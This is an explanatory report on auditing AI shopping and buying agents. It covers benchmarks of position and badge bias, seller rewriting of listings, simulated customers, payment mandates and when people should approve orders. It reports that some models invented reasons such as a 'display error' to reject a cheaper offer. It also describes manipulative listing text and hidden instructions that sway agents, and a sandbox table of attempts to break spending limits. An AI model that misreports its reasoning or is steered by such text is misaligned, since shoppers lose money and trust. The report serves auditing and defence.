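One check is to compare every claim in a rewritten description with the product's specification sheet. Kong and colleagues checked the numbers this way with JEV, a model that chooses among fixed answers and gives a probability for each. JEV flagged 86 of the 400 rewritten descriptions for figures that the specifications contradicted or did not support.

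Eighty of the flags were for one strategy, Statistics Addition, whose instructions allow hypothetical data. It produced invented figures such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". JEV flagged only one of the 80 descriptions from CORE, the strategy that changed the rankings most. When the researchers moved all flagged products to the bottom of ChatGPT's rankings, CORE's share of first places did not fall but rose from 82.5% to 86.3%.

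JEV was right on 90.7% of 194 test cases from other collections, missing 13 bad claims and wrongly flagging five good ones. It also matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers on all 50 rewritten descriptions they read. However, all ten descriptions the majority flagged came from Statistics Addition, so the sample hardly tested whether JEV caught subtler errors.

JEV checked neither the rewritten reviews nor claims without numbers, such as "whisper-quiet". A seller has no right to rewrite its customers' reviews, so a more realistic test would leave them unchanged and measure the effect of rewriting the description alone. If the Halden 3's specification sheet contains the wrong noise rating, a description that repeats it will pass JEV's check. Finding that error requires a noise measurement from someone other than the seller.

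Assistants can also check claims before ranking products. In *SafeGEO*, the best defence was to make the model first list the evidence for and against important claims. This reduced how often flawed products entered the top three, from 78.3% to 39.1% for Qwen and from 90.9% to 73.2% for Devstral. Asking for reasons and citations without this check raised that rate for both models. It lowered the rate for Gemma but made Gemma's rankings much worse overall. Telling models to ignore instructions hidden in the sources made little difference, because most of the misleading text contained false evidence rather than instructions.

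### Labels and limits on sellers' text

Google forbids attempts to manipulate its AI answers, but the ban doesn't show shoppers which sources have a commercial interest. Wen, Zhang and colleagues propose that assistants label an answer when one of its sources has a clear commercial connection, such as an affiliate link or a sponsorship tag in the page's code. They recommend using clear signals like these to avoid false alarms. This approach would miss the Halden 3 seller's advice site, because the seller has no reason to tag its own articles.

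Labels can affect models as well as people. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) reports an exploratory experiment in which agents chose between paired listings for software tools, with one listing in each pair full of sales language. Adding a "Sponsored" label to the sales-heavy listing made four of the five models choose it less often, by 26 to 34 percentage points. A general warning that some tools came from commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one model. The effect could differ for consumer products.

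Labelling text as machine-written could mislead a model about its quality. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models judged which of two passages better captured a literary style. They chose the machine-written passage about half the time without labels, 40% of the time when it was labelled as AI-written, and 63% when it was falsely labelled as human-written. According to the Princeton Center for Digital Humanities' *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (2025), this bias was 2.5 times as strong in models as in the 556 people tested. An assistant that used such labels in its rankings might mark down an accurate listing because it was labelled as machine-written.

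Another option is to limit which parts of a seller's text can influence the choice. Wang tested this with tools where numerical limits mattered, such as how many email recipients a tool could handle. When the listings were in prose and the unsuitable tool's listing included praise, GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose the suitable tool 49% of the time. Putting the limits in structured fields raised this to 75%, and removing the praise as well raised it to 88%. A shopping assistant could take a purifier's noise rating and room size from the product feed and ignore the sales copy. The seller still fills in those fields, so someone would need to check them.

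### Telling helpful rewriting from misleading rewriting

Some rewriting helps buyers. If the Halden 3's noise rating appears only on the last page of a manual, moving it to the top of the listing helps an assistant match the purifier to someone who wants a quiet one. Penalising all optimised text would hurt sellers who had only made their listings clearer.

*SafeGEO* provides some evidence that accurate rewrites can improve recommendations. Replacing a flawed product's source with an accurate rewrite that still stated the product's main limitation lowered the share of top recommendations that failed a firm requirement, from 22.7% to 16.9% for Gemma and from 30.5% to 24.2% for Qwen. Devstral showed no improvement.

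Martinez suggests four conditions for legitimate rewriting. The facts and qualifications must stay true, the evidence must be verifiable, the page must not contain hidden instructions to the model, and the seller must disclose its commercial interest and treat competitors fairly. An auditor can check most of these by reading the page and comparing it with the specifications.

The auditor can also test whether the rewrite improves the match between products and shoppers. If the Halden 3 purifier suits small bedrooms but not large living rooms, the auditor would ask the assistant for recommendations for both, using the original listing and then the rewritten one. A helpful rewrite should raise the purifier's rank for bedrooms and leave it unchanged or lower it for living rooms. If its rank rises for both, the assistant is probably favoring the new wording without making better matches. The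 auditor can include an accurate rewrite of the same length as a control to see how much of the change comes from clearer presentation.

The unsuitable cases should include products that narrowly miss a numerical requirement. In Wang's main study, praise never led the models to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when a tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, GPT-5.4-nano chose it in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it.

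## Testing what a buying agent chooses

When a buying agent can place an order by itself, the shopper may not learn which product it chose until the parcel arrives. An auditor can test such an agent in a mock shop by changing the listings and recording what it buys. The simplest tests have one right answer, such as the only purifier under $150 or the cheaper of two identical ones. Next, the auditor shuffles positions, prices, ratings and badges to measure how strongly each affects the choice, then lets a seller rewrite its listing in response. The auditor needs to repeat all the tests whenever the provider updates the model.

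In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) ran this sequence in a mock online shop called ACES. It stocks eight products in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, all based on Amazon listings. The agent looks at a screenshot of one category's products in two rows of four, explains its reasoning and adds one product to the cart. It can't open product pages, so ACES tests only the choice from a page of results. The default instructions are to choose something that would suit a typical person.

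The main results cover three models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all running without step-by-step reasoning. Providers have since released much stronger models. An auditor can reuse the method on a current agent, but the error rates may no longer apply.

### Purchases with one right answer

The researchers first stated a budget, colour or brand that only one of the eight products matched. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the wrong colour in 3.8% of trials but made no other mistakes.

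Next they showed each model eight copies of the same listing that differed only in price or only in rating, without saying which to prefer. A model picking at random would miss the best copy 87.5% of the time. The table shows how often each model missed it.

| Difference between the copies | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is 1% cheaper | 0.5% | 9.3% | 1.0% |
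| One is 10% cheaper | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| All prices vary, typically by about 30 cents | 8.3% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| All prices vary, typically by about 20% | 4.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| One has a rating 0.1 stars higher | 28.7% | 15.1% | 0.0% |

Small variations in all the prices didn't reduce errors for the two models that made most of the mistakes, although Allouah and colleagues write that varying all the prices does. Claude Sonnet 4 missed the cheapest copy far more often when all the prices differed slightly than when one copy had a 1% discount. With eight slightly different prices, the cheapest may be only a few cents below the next, so the auditor should report that gap alongside the error rate.

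Missing a 1% discount on a $150 purifier costs the shopper only $1.50. The models' explanations for their mistakes are more worrying. Some described identical-looking listings as the same, but others identified the better offer and gave a reason for rejecting it, such as a preference for the "standard" price or a claim that the lower one was a display error. A genuine price cut could therefore lose a seller the sale. The explanations are generated text, so they don't prove what caused the choice.

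### Measuring the effect of each feature

Most purchases have no single right choice. A shopper might reasonably pay $10 more for a purifier with better reviews, so the auditor measures how much each feature changes the agent's choices instead of marking each choice right or wrong.

For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products and multiplied each price by a random factor, which left about two-thirds of prices between 26% below and 35% above the original. They also changed the ratings and review counts, and randomly added "Sponsored" labels, an "Overall Pick" badge and a low-stock notice. Because the badges were random, they weren't correlated with other qualities the agent might have noticed.

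They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard way to analyse choices from a list. It gives product j on page i a score:

V(i,j) = position effect + badge effects + β₁ × ln(price) + β₂ × rating + β₃ × ln(number of reviews) + θ(j)

The β values are coefficients, which state how much each feature adds to the score or takes away. θ(j) is the product's own appeal, such as its brand, which stays the same on every page. The model converts the scores into probabilities:

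probability of choosing j = exp(V(i,j)) / sum of exp(V) over all eight products

Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the agent's recorded choices most likely. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient for being in the top row was 1.224. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top therefore multiplies the odds of choosing it by exp(1.224), or about 3.4.

Suppose all eight products are identical and the column makes no difference. The four products in the top row each have a weight of 3.4 and the four in the bottom row each have a weight of 1, for a total of 17.6. Claude Sonnet 4 would then choose each top-row product about 19% of the time (3.4/17.6) and each bottom-row product about 6% of the time (1/17.6). The top row would get 77% of the sales purely because of its position.

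Columns matter, and each model favoured different ones. If all the products were identical, the coefficients imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left one 37% of the time, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the two middle columns. No single layout therefore treats sellers equally across all three agents, but a shop can shuffle the order for each visit.

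The next table applies the coefficients to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. Each figure is the chance that the agent chooses it after a single change.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |
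| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Raise the price by 10% | 9% | 9% | 8% |

The "Sponsored" label makes an agent less likely to choose a product, but a better position could more than offset this. If a seller bought a place in the top row, Claude Sonnet 4's chance of choosing the product would rise from 10% to about 25%, even with the label. The retailer controls both the position and the "Overall Pick" badge, so an auditor should also check how the retailer awards the badge and whether sellers can influence the decision.

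Dividing a feature's coefficient by the size of the price coefficient shows how much more a seller could charge without losing sales. For Claude Sonnet 4 and the top row, the multiplier is exp(1.224/1.623), or 2.13, so the seller could more than double the price. That estimate is uncertain, because the random changes raised fewer than one price in 100 by that much. An extra 0.1 stars would offset a 35% price increase, which is well within the range tested.

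Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only weakened the effect of position for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding an instruction to prioritise price made all three between three and six times as sensitive to price and greatly reduced the influence of the "Overall Pick" badge, but some preference for certain positions remained. Given a plain text list, similar to a product feed, instead of a screenshot, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third, so switching agents from web pages to feeds won't remove position bias.

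### Expressing a sentence's influence as a price

ACES calculates these price trade-offs from a fitted model. Buecheler and colleagues measure them directly with a price-equivalent test, which raises the price of a product with an added sentence to find the increase at which an agent chooses it half the time. They try eight increases from 0% to 26%, and at each one the sentence appears equally often on either product and in either position. If the agent chose the product with the added sentence 62% of the time at a 12% increase and 44% at 18%, a straight line between those points would cross 50% at 16%. On a $150 purifier, the sentence would be worth $24 to the seller.

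Ranking descriptions by the price increase needed to cancel their advantage can reverse the order given by counting wins. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose headphones described as having "only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, but a 1.6% price increase cancelled the advantage. It chose a product described as kept by nine in ten buyers over one described as returned by one in ten only 72% of the time, but the price had to rise by 22.3% to reduce that share to half. The influence of an expert recommendation depended on its relevance to the product. "Recommended by audio experts" offset a price increase of 19.8% for headphones and 1.9% for a coffee machine.

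The test needs a control for how much price affects the agent's choices. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, GPT-4o chose the more expensive one 1% of the time, while Amazon's Nova Micro chose it 44% of the time. Nova Micro also kept choosing the product with the strongest sales claims, even at more than double the price. This may mostly reflect low sensitivity to price rather than extreme susceptibility to marketing.

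The value of a good position differs greatly between the two studies. Buecheler and colleagues found that being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price for price-sensitive models, whereas ACES reports that the top row was worth about double the price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. The studies tested different models, but their different designs probably explain more of the gap. A small price difference is easy to act on when two products are otherwise alike, but on a page of eight different products it competes with brands, ratings and reviews. An auditor should therefore measure price-equivalents on pages like those the agent will use.

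The study's rankings are more dependable than its exact percentages, because it covers only six product pairs in each of two categories, and rewording the agent's instructions changed the results for strong sentences by up to eight percentage points. The study dates from October 2026, but its reference model, GPT-4o, is much older.

### Comparing agents with people

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared agents with human shoppers in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. They used ABxLab, software that alters web pages before an agent reads them. Agents running on 17 models opened two product pages and put one product in the cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of similar products at a time and ran more than 80,000 trials. They also asked 30 people to make 50 choices each from the original pairs.

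A higher rating made people five percentage points more likely to choose a product. For 14 of the 17 models, the effect was roughly 30 to 80 points. When the researchers used pairs with equal ratings, price had a much larger effect on the models' choices. GPT-5's preference for the cheaper product rose from 24.5 points to 75.5, and OpenAI o3's rose from 15.2 to 83.3. A test in which ratings always differ would therefore be a poor guide to how these agents behave when ratings are tied.

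The order of the pages also mattered more when the products were otherwise similar. When ratings and prices were equal, most models were more likely to choose the page they had opened second. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, chose the first almost every time, whatever the ratings or prices. An auditor who always used the same page order could mistake the effect of order for a preference for one seller's product.

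The researchers also inserted sales messages at random. A claim that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick had the largest effect on average, followed by a buy-one-get-one-free offer. When ratings and prices were equal, the messages as a group changed GPT-5's choices by 53 points and Llama 4 Maverick's by 10. A real Wirecutter recommendation would be useful evidence, but a seller can type the same claim into a listing, so a good agent would look for the review before relying on it.

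Cherep and colleagues call the agents strongly biased, but a large effect isn't always a fault. A shopper who always bought the better-rated of two similar products would show a 100-point effect. ACES counts an agent as wrong if it overlooks an advantage of 0.1 stars, while ABxLab treats near-total reliance on ratings as a weakness. Both standards can be right, because the ACES copies differed only in rating, while the ABxLab products also differed in other ways. Before running such a test, an auditor has to decide what a good choice would be.

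The human figures are also uncertain. People were 9.4 points more likely to choose the cheaper product, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so its margin of error must be at least as large. The true effect could be anywhere from zero to nearly 19 points. Even 19 points is far below the strongest price effects among the models, but this range overlaps with several of the weaker ones.

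The agents' behaviour changed sharply when their instructions described the user. Expert claims lost nearly all their influence when the instructions said the user didn't trust expert recommendations. Agents told that the user valued such recommendations followed them almost every time and gave little weight to price or rating. A result for a generic shopper may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent chooses for someone on a tight budget. The auditor should repeat the test with instructions that real customers give, including some that mention two priorities at once.

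### Letting the seller respond

Sellers will change their listings once they learn what agents prefer. In ACES, GPT-4.1 also acted as a seller-side agent. Allouah and colleagues gave it a screenshot of the shop, one product's features and each competitor's share of the buying agent's purchases. They told it to improve the product's title without inventing features, then tested the old and new titles on the same 200 shuffled pages.

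On average, the new titles raised the product's share of sales by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But in three-quarters of the 24 combinations of category and buyer, the change wasn't statistically significant. The significant gains ranged from 9 points to almost 24. With 24 comparisons, about one of these gains could be due to chance.

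The largest gain with GPT-4.1 came from an Aothia desk mat. The seller-side agent moved "PU leather", "non-slip" and "waterproof" closer to the start of the title and added the word "large". The mat's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4 and an insignificant 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In its notes, the agent had recommended mentioning a large size only "if true", but it still put the word in the final title. The mat measures 23.6 by 13.7 inches, so "large" may be fair, but an auditor should check additions like this.

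Real sellers usually can't see how often an agent picks their rivals, though they could get similar data at little cost by running a mock shop with a publicly available model. The experiment also let only one seller change its title, and only once. If all eight sellers changed their titles, some of the gains might cancel out. The experiment measured an agent's purchases, while the tests of GEO on live pages measured recommendations, but the agent still chose from a page the researchers had supplied.

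Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. The best models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search gave them ideal candidates, and performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer.

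A test with a fixed page can't reveal that weakness, because all the offers appear at once. An auditor could look for it in a deployed agent by having several sellers submit the same offers repeatedly and varying who replies first. A simple remedy would be to make the agent wait until a deadline before comparing all the proposals, although it might still favour the one at the top of its list.

### Repeating the tests after an update

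During Allouah and colleagues' study, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The researchers reran the tests with the same products and prices. The most frequently chosen office lamp changed from a Torchstar to a Sunmory, and the most frequently chosen toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The Fitbit Versa's share of fitness watch sales fell by 25 percentage points, and a Kenmore model's share of washing machine sales fell by nearly 26. The preview version had been slightly more likely to choose products in the bottom row, while the official release was more likely to choose those in the top row.

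For a seller, such an update can have the same effect as suddenly losing a large group of customers, even though the product hasn't changed. It could also invalidate an audit. For example, a report that Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row would have been out of date when the official version came out.

A model's choices can also change while its version name stays the same. Allouah and colleagues repeated their main experiment in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the original. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave similar results, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row had grown significantly. An auditor should keep a fixed set of test pages and run it on a schedule and after announced updates, recording the date and exact model version each time. With 500 pages per category, the sampling error for a product with half the sales is about plus or minus four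 percentage points, so a drop of 25 points would be easy to detect.

### Finding out what the shopper needs

ACES and ABxLab give the agent all its information about the shopper at the start, but real shoppers often leave out details. In November, Visa (2026) released a benchmark that tests whether an agent asks for the missing details before it buys. In one scenario, a customer wants a television and mentions a relative's favourite brand, but doesn't mention the budget or that the television must work with a games console. The agent has to find out these requirements by talking to the customer, then choose a suitable product or decide that none is good enough.

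Visa tested 22 models on 15 scenarios, with three attempts at each, for 990 runs in total. Each agent therefore made 45 shopping trips, though press coverage, including Wahba's article, reported 15. To pass, an agent had to uncover every requirement and make the right decision about whether to buy. The models passed 57.2% of runs. Visa fails an agent that buys the right television without asking enough questions and passes one that correctly buys nothing, so the pass rate isn't quite the share of runs that ended in a suitable purchase.

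About 54% of the failed runs, or 23% of all runs, still ended in a purchase. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer by luck. A spending limit would cap the cost of the others, but it wouldn't ensure that the agent bought the right product, such as a television that works with the customer's console.

The agents were also inconsistent. A model passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time. If each model either always passed or always failed a given scenario, that figure would equal the average pass rate of 57.2%. If every attempt had an independent 57.2% chance of success, it would be about 19%, so pass rates differed between models or scenarios. An auditor who ran each scenario once would get a fair estimate of the average pass rate but could not tell how often an agent would fail a task it had just completed.

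The two best agents each passed 82% of their runs. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) identifies them as versions of Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse. A Claude agent came third with 76%. Each agent had 45 runs, so the gap is three passes, too few to show which agent is better.

Visa also reports that the five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because a run can pass only if the model uncovers every requirement. The result therefore doesn't show how much asking more questions improves the final choice. To show that, Visa would need to report how often the chosen product met the customer's needs, regardless of what the agent had asked.

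Visa has a commercial interest in these results because it sells payment services for AI agents. In its announcement, it presents those services as a way to build the trust that consumers lack. A high failure rate supports that case, while the 82% for the best models supports its message that agents will soon be good enough to use. But the benchmark doesn't test payment, the step Visa's services handle, and Visa has put replays of the runs online for others to check. It plans to add ordering and payment to later versions.

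### Using simulated customers as testers

Visa's test used another AI agent as the customer. Testers can run hundreds of conversations this way with the same hidden requirements, but the results are useful only if the simulated customer behaves enough like a person.

In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), Sun, Lu and colleagues tested this with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Forty people each used Rufus for two shopping tasks, such as finding a computer monitor or a hiking jacket within a budget. The researchers then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to simulate each person from a description of their background, habits and preferences. The simulated customers did the same tasks on Amazon and answered the same survey as the participants.

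The simulated customers completed the tasks in about as many turns as people did and usually made the same decision about whether to buy. But the simulated customer and the person chose the same product in only about 2% of the pairs, or one or two of the 80 shopping sessions. Their conversations also diverged soon after the opening request, and the simulated customers often explored a wider range of products.

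The agreement on whether to buy is weaker evidence than its score of 0.9 suggests. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of simulated purchases that matched a real one with the share of real purchases that the simulated customers reproduced. If 82% of the people bought something, a simulated customer that always bought would also score 0.9. An auditor needs separate results for the people who decided not to buy, because an agent that buys when it shouldn't may cause the most harm.

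The 2% figure may understate how well the simulation works. Amazon sells thousands of monitors and jackets, and Rufus can give different answers to the same question, so the same person might not choose the same product twice. The study lacks a comparison with people repeating their own tasks a week later. But the researchers built the simulated customers partly from each person's recorded behaviour and feedback in the same study, so a simulation based only on a survey might match people less closely.

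The simulated customers rated Rufus similarly to people for qualities such as relevance and coherence, and gave similar design feedback. They reported less satisfaction with their own experience than people did, but a stronger preference for shopping by chat over ordinary search. A company that relied on them could therefore underestimate how much its customers enjoy the assistant and overestimate how many want to use it.

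Buecheler and colleagues cite another study of 31,865 real shopping sessions, in which the best model without extra training predicted a shopper's next action less than 12% of the time. The models also tended to buy more often than people. In a test like Visa's, a simulated customer that buys too readily could accept an unsuitable television that a person would refuse.

Simulated customers are better suited to finding an agent's failures than to estimating how often real shoppers will encounter them. An auditor could use thousands of simulated conversations to find the requirements an agent tends to miss, then have people repeat a few hundred of them, including cases where the right decision is to buy nothing. If people reveal their needs less readily than the simulated customers, the agent's pass rate will be lower in practice.

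## Authorising purchases and deciding when a person must approve

After a buying agent chooses the Halden 3, it needs permission to spend the shopper's money. Suppose the shopper has used an app to limit the purchase to a quiet purifier for up to $150 from one of three shops. The agent fills a cart and identifies itself, and the shop decides whether to deal with it. A card network or payment company then issues a credential that works only for this order or within narrow limits. The shop uses the credential to take payment and confirms the order, and each company keeps a record of its part.

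Payment systems for agents differ mainly in who signs what. A signer creates a digital signature with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed and whether the text has changed since.

### Google's signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, signed records of what a person has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds. A Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy particular items, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them.

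If the shopper is present, the shop signs the finished cart and sends it to the agent. The agent's software puts a hash of the cart, a short code calculated from its contents, into both mandates. The shopper then reviews the order on a trusted screen and approves it. If someone later changed the price from $139 to $149, the hash would no longer match and the shop would have to reject the mandate. The specification requires deterministic code, not a language model, to run the approval screen and check the mandates, because it treats the agent as a potential attacker.

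If the shopper won't be present, they approve "open" mandates in advance. These contain limits instead of a finished cart. The limits can cover acceptable merchants and items, as the payments company Eco explains. An open mandate also includes the agent's public key, so a different agent can't use it. When the agent has a suitable cart, it signs the final mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The shop checks the cart against the limits, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment. The agent should show each company only the limits it needs, so a shop could confirm that it is on the approved list without learning the shopper's budget.

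AP2 also lets companies rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the shopper's own signature. The evidence of approval then depends on the provider's honesty and security, so an auditor should find out which method a system uses.

The rule against reusing a mandate also needs testing. An agent may not present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. The agent is responsible for following this rule, even though AP2 is designed on the assumption that only the agent could be hostile. An auditor could submit the same mandate at two shops to see whether the credential company blocks the second order.

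AP2 is still changing. According to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, announced in May 2026 that it had received AP2 and Mastercard's related Verifiable Intent as contributions. Two FIDO working groups are to continue the standardisation, according to AP2. Each mandate carries a version number that the checking software must match exactly, so an auditor can record which version a system uses.

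### OpenAI and Stripe's restricted tokens

OpenAI and Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol to run ChatGPT's Instant Checkout. Meta has since joined them as a maintainer, and the stable version is dated 17 April 2026, according to xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol*.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol puts the limits in the payment token. Under its *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI sends the shopper's payment details and a spending allowance to the merchant's payment provider. The provider returns a single-use token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant to complete the sale. At launch, OpenAI said each token worked only for specific amounts and merchants. The merchant can also refuse a particular agent or transaction, according to the protocol's website.

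Eco explains that the AI platform signs the request for a token and the payment provider signs the token itself. The *Agentic Commerce Protocol* from Checkout.com, a payment company, requires the request to be signed with HMAC-SHA256. This method uses one secret key that both companies hold. The signature assures Checkout.com that the request came from the platform, but it can't prove this to an outsider, because Checkout.com could have produced the same signature. The request must include the card details, allowance, billing address and risk signals, but it doesn't need a signature from the shopper. Evidence that the shopper agreed has to come from somewhere else, most likely the platform's own logs.

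The confirmation step in Instant Checkout was a product rule. The token's limits would work just as well if an agent placed the order alone, so an auditor has to check the product's approval settings as well as the protocol it uses.

### Card networks and ChatGPT Wallet

Visa and Mastercard already issue substitute card numbers, called tokens, for phone payments, and are adapting them for purchases by AI agents. A Visa executive told Fortune (2026) that the company is using Visa Intelligent Commerce to change its tokens and the data it collects with each payment. PaymentsJournal describes this scheme and Mastercard's, Agent Pay, as built to handle a whole transaction with little involvement from the customer. Mastercard also plans to let agents buy for businesses. For example, a coffee shop could authorise an agent to buy advertising for a launch.

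Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, lets a shop identify whose software is browsing its pages, which a payment token can't do. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a public key from a directory of approved agents. The signature covers the web address, the time and a one-time code, which makes it hard for an impostor to copy the signature and use it elsewhere. The check confirms the agent's identity but doesn't ensure that the agent makes good choices.

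OpenAI built ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The card network issues a token only after the shopper has approved the cart. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, and neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card details. So a shop can accept Wallet through its existing checkout.

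*ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a shop's fraud filters may still block an approved order. According to Constantin, OpenAI has published guidance for businesses and is working with fraud-prevention firms and payment providers to reduce such refusals.

| System | What is signed or approved | By whom | Can the agent buy with no person present? |
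|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, shopper present | The finished cart and both mandates | The shop signs the cart; the shopper or a trusted provider signs the mandates | No |
| AP2, shopper absent | The limits, then the final mandates | The shopper or a trusted provider signs the limits; the agent signs the final mandates | Yes |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The token request and the token | The AI platform signs the request; the payment provider signs the token | Not in Instant Checkout, which required confirmation |
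| Visa and Mastercard schemes | With Visa's protocol, the agent's web requests | The agent | The networks intend this, within limits the user sets |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Each purchase | The shopper, with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan | Not yet |

An auditor should ask OpenAI whether a bank or shop can verify Wallet's approval records independently or has to take OpenAI's word for them.

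### What a purchase record can prove

With a full set of AP2 records, an investigator can recalculate the hashes, check the signatures and confirm that a $139 order for the Halden 3 was within the shopper's limits. The records also show which terms the shop offered and whether the payment company accepted the payment.

The shop's signature proves that it offered the purifier on those terms, not that its description of the purifier is true. If the shopper set a limit of 30 decibels, the software could compare it only with the noise rating the seller had entered, so the purifier might be louder. An order can also meet every limit and still be a poor choice. AP2 doesn't cover how the agent works out what the shopper wants, so a valid mandate can still reflect a misunderstanding.

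An auditor can test the limits by trying to break them in a sandbox, a test version of the system that moves no real money.

| Attempt | Who should stop it under AP2 |
|---|---|
| Change the price after the shopper approves the cart | The shop, because the hash no longer matches |
| Add an item that the open mandate doesn't allow | The shop |
| Spend more than the Payment Mandate allows | The credential provider or the card network |
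| Sign with a different agent's key | The shop and the credential provider |
| Use the payment credential for a different cart | The shop's payment processor |
| Use one open mandate for two orders | The agent, though the credential provider should catch it too |

The auditor should also ask for the records of some orders that are several months old, because a signature is of little use in a dispute if nobody can find the signed document. The shop or agent may hold the checkout records, while the payment companies hold the payment records. AP2 sets no rules on how long to keep these records or how to retrieve them.

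### Deciding which orders to review

A person can catch some of the agent's mistakes before it pays, but reviewing takes time. If p is the share of orders the agent gets wrong, c is the share of those errors a reviewer catches, L is the loss from an error and r is the cost of a review, then reviewing pays when:

p × c × L > r

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent gets 10% of orders wrong, a reviewer catches half of the errors, and a review costs $1, or two minutes of someone's time at $30 an hour. Each review then saves an average of 5% of what an error would cost, so it is worthwhile when an error would cost more than $20 ($1 / 0.05). If the agent got only 2% of orders wrong, the threshold would rise to $100.

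Reviewers also reject some good orders. If they rejected 2% of the good ones, at a cost of $10 each in delay and repeated work, that would add 18 cents to the average cost of a review and raise the threshold from $20 to $23.60.

The loss from an error can differ greatly from the price. An unsuitable $150 purifier might cost only $10 in time and postage if the shop accepts returns, so reviewing the order would save 50 cents on average. Buying a $40 ticket for the wrong date could lose the full $40, so a review would save $2 on average. A rule based only on price would send the purifier for review before the ticket.

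In this example, a household's agent places 200 orders a year. An error would cost the household $5 on each of 160 orders, $30 on each of another 30, and $200 on each of the remaining ten, which are non-refundable. The table uses the same error rate, catch rate and review cost as before.

| Orders reviewed | Number of reviews | Cost | Average loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every order | 200 | $200 | $185 | −$15 |
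| Those that could lose more than $20 | 40 | $40 | $145 | $105 |
| Only the ten non-refundable orders | 10 | $10 | $100 | $90 |

Reviewing only the irreversible orders gives most of the benefit with a quarter of the reviews that the $20 rule requires. But the software has to know which orders are irreversible, and a seller might mention "final sale" only in the small print. If the return terms are unclear, it is safer to treat the order as irreversible by default.

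A price threshold is easier to enforce because the software needs only the order total. But an agent could place four $45 orders without triggering a $50 threshold, so the shopper also needs a limit on total spending per week or month.

Reviewing only orders from new sellers is meant to catch fake shops and unfamiliar return policies. If a bad order could lose the buyer $10, a $1 review that catches half of the errors saves money only if more than 20% of such orders go wrong. The rule also depends on what the software counts as a seller. If it recognises only the marketplace, it would skip the review when an unknown company sells the Halden 3 on a familiar marketplace.

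A household could combine these rules by reviewing irreversible or expensive orders and first purchases from a seller, while letting the agent buy replacement filters within a monthly limit. A company would probably need lower approval thresholds for staff who can't easily return goods, and a second reviewer for very large orders.

### When approval becomes routine

The catch rate of 50% is the weakest assumption, because people who approve many correct orders may stop reading them. There is little published evidence on shopping approvals, but people respond this way to other repeated prompts.

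*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. They became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But acceptance did not decline steadily in the months after a new alert was introduced, which suggests that volume and repetition matter more than time alone.

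Whether people heed a prompt also depends on its type. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a quarter of its warnings about malware and phishing. Many of the connection warnings were false alarms, so ignoring them could be sensible. If the purchases people are asked to approve are nearly always right, they could likewise learn to approve without checking.

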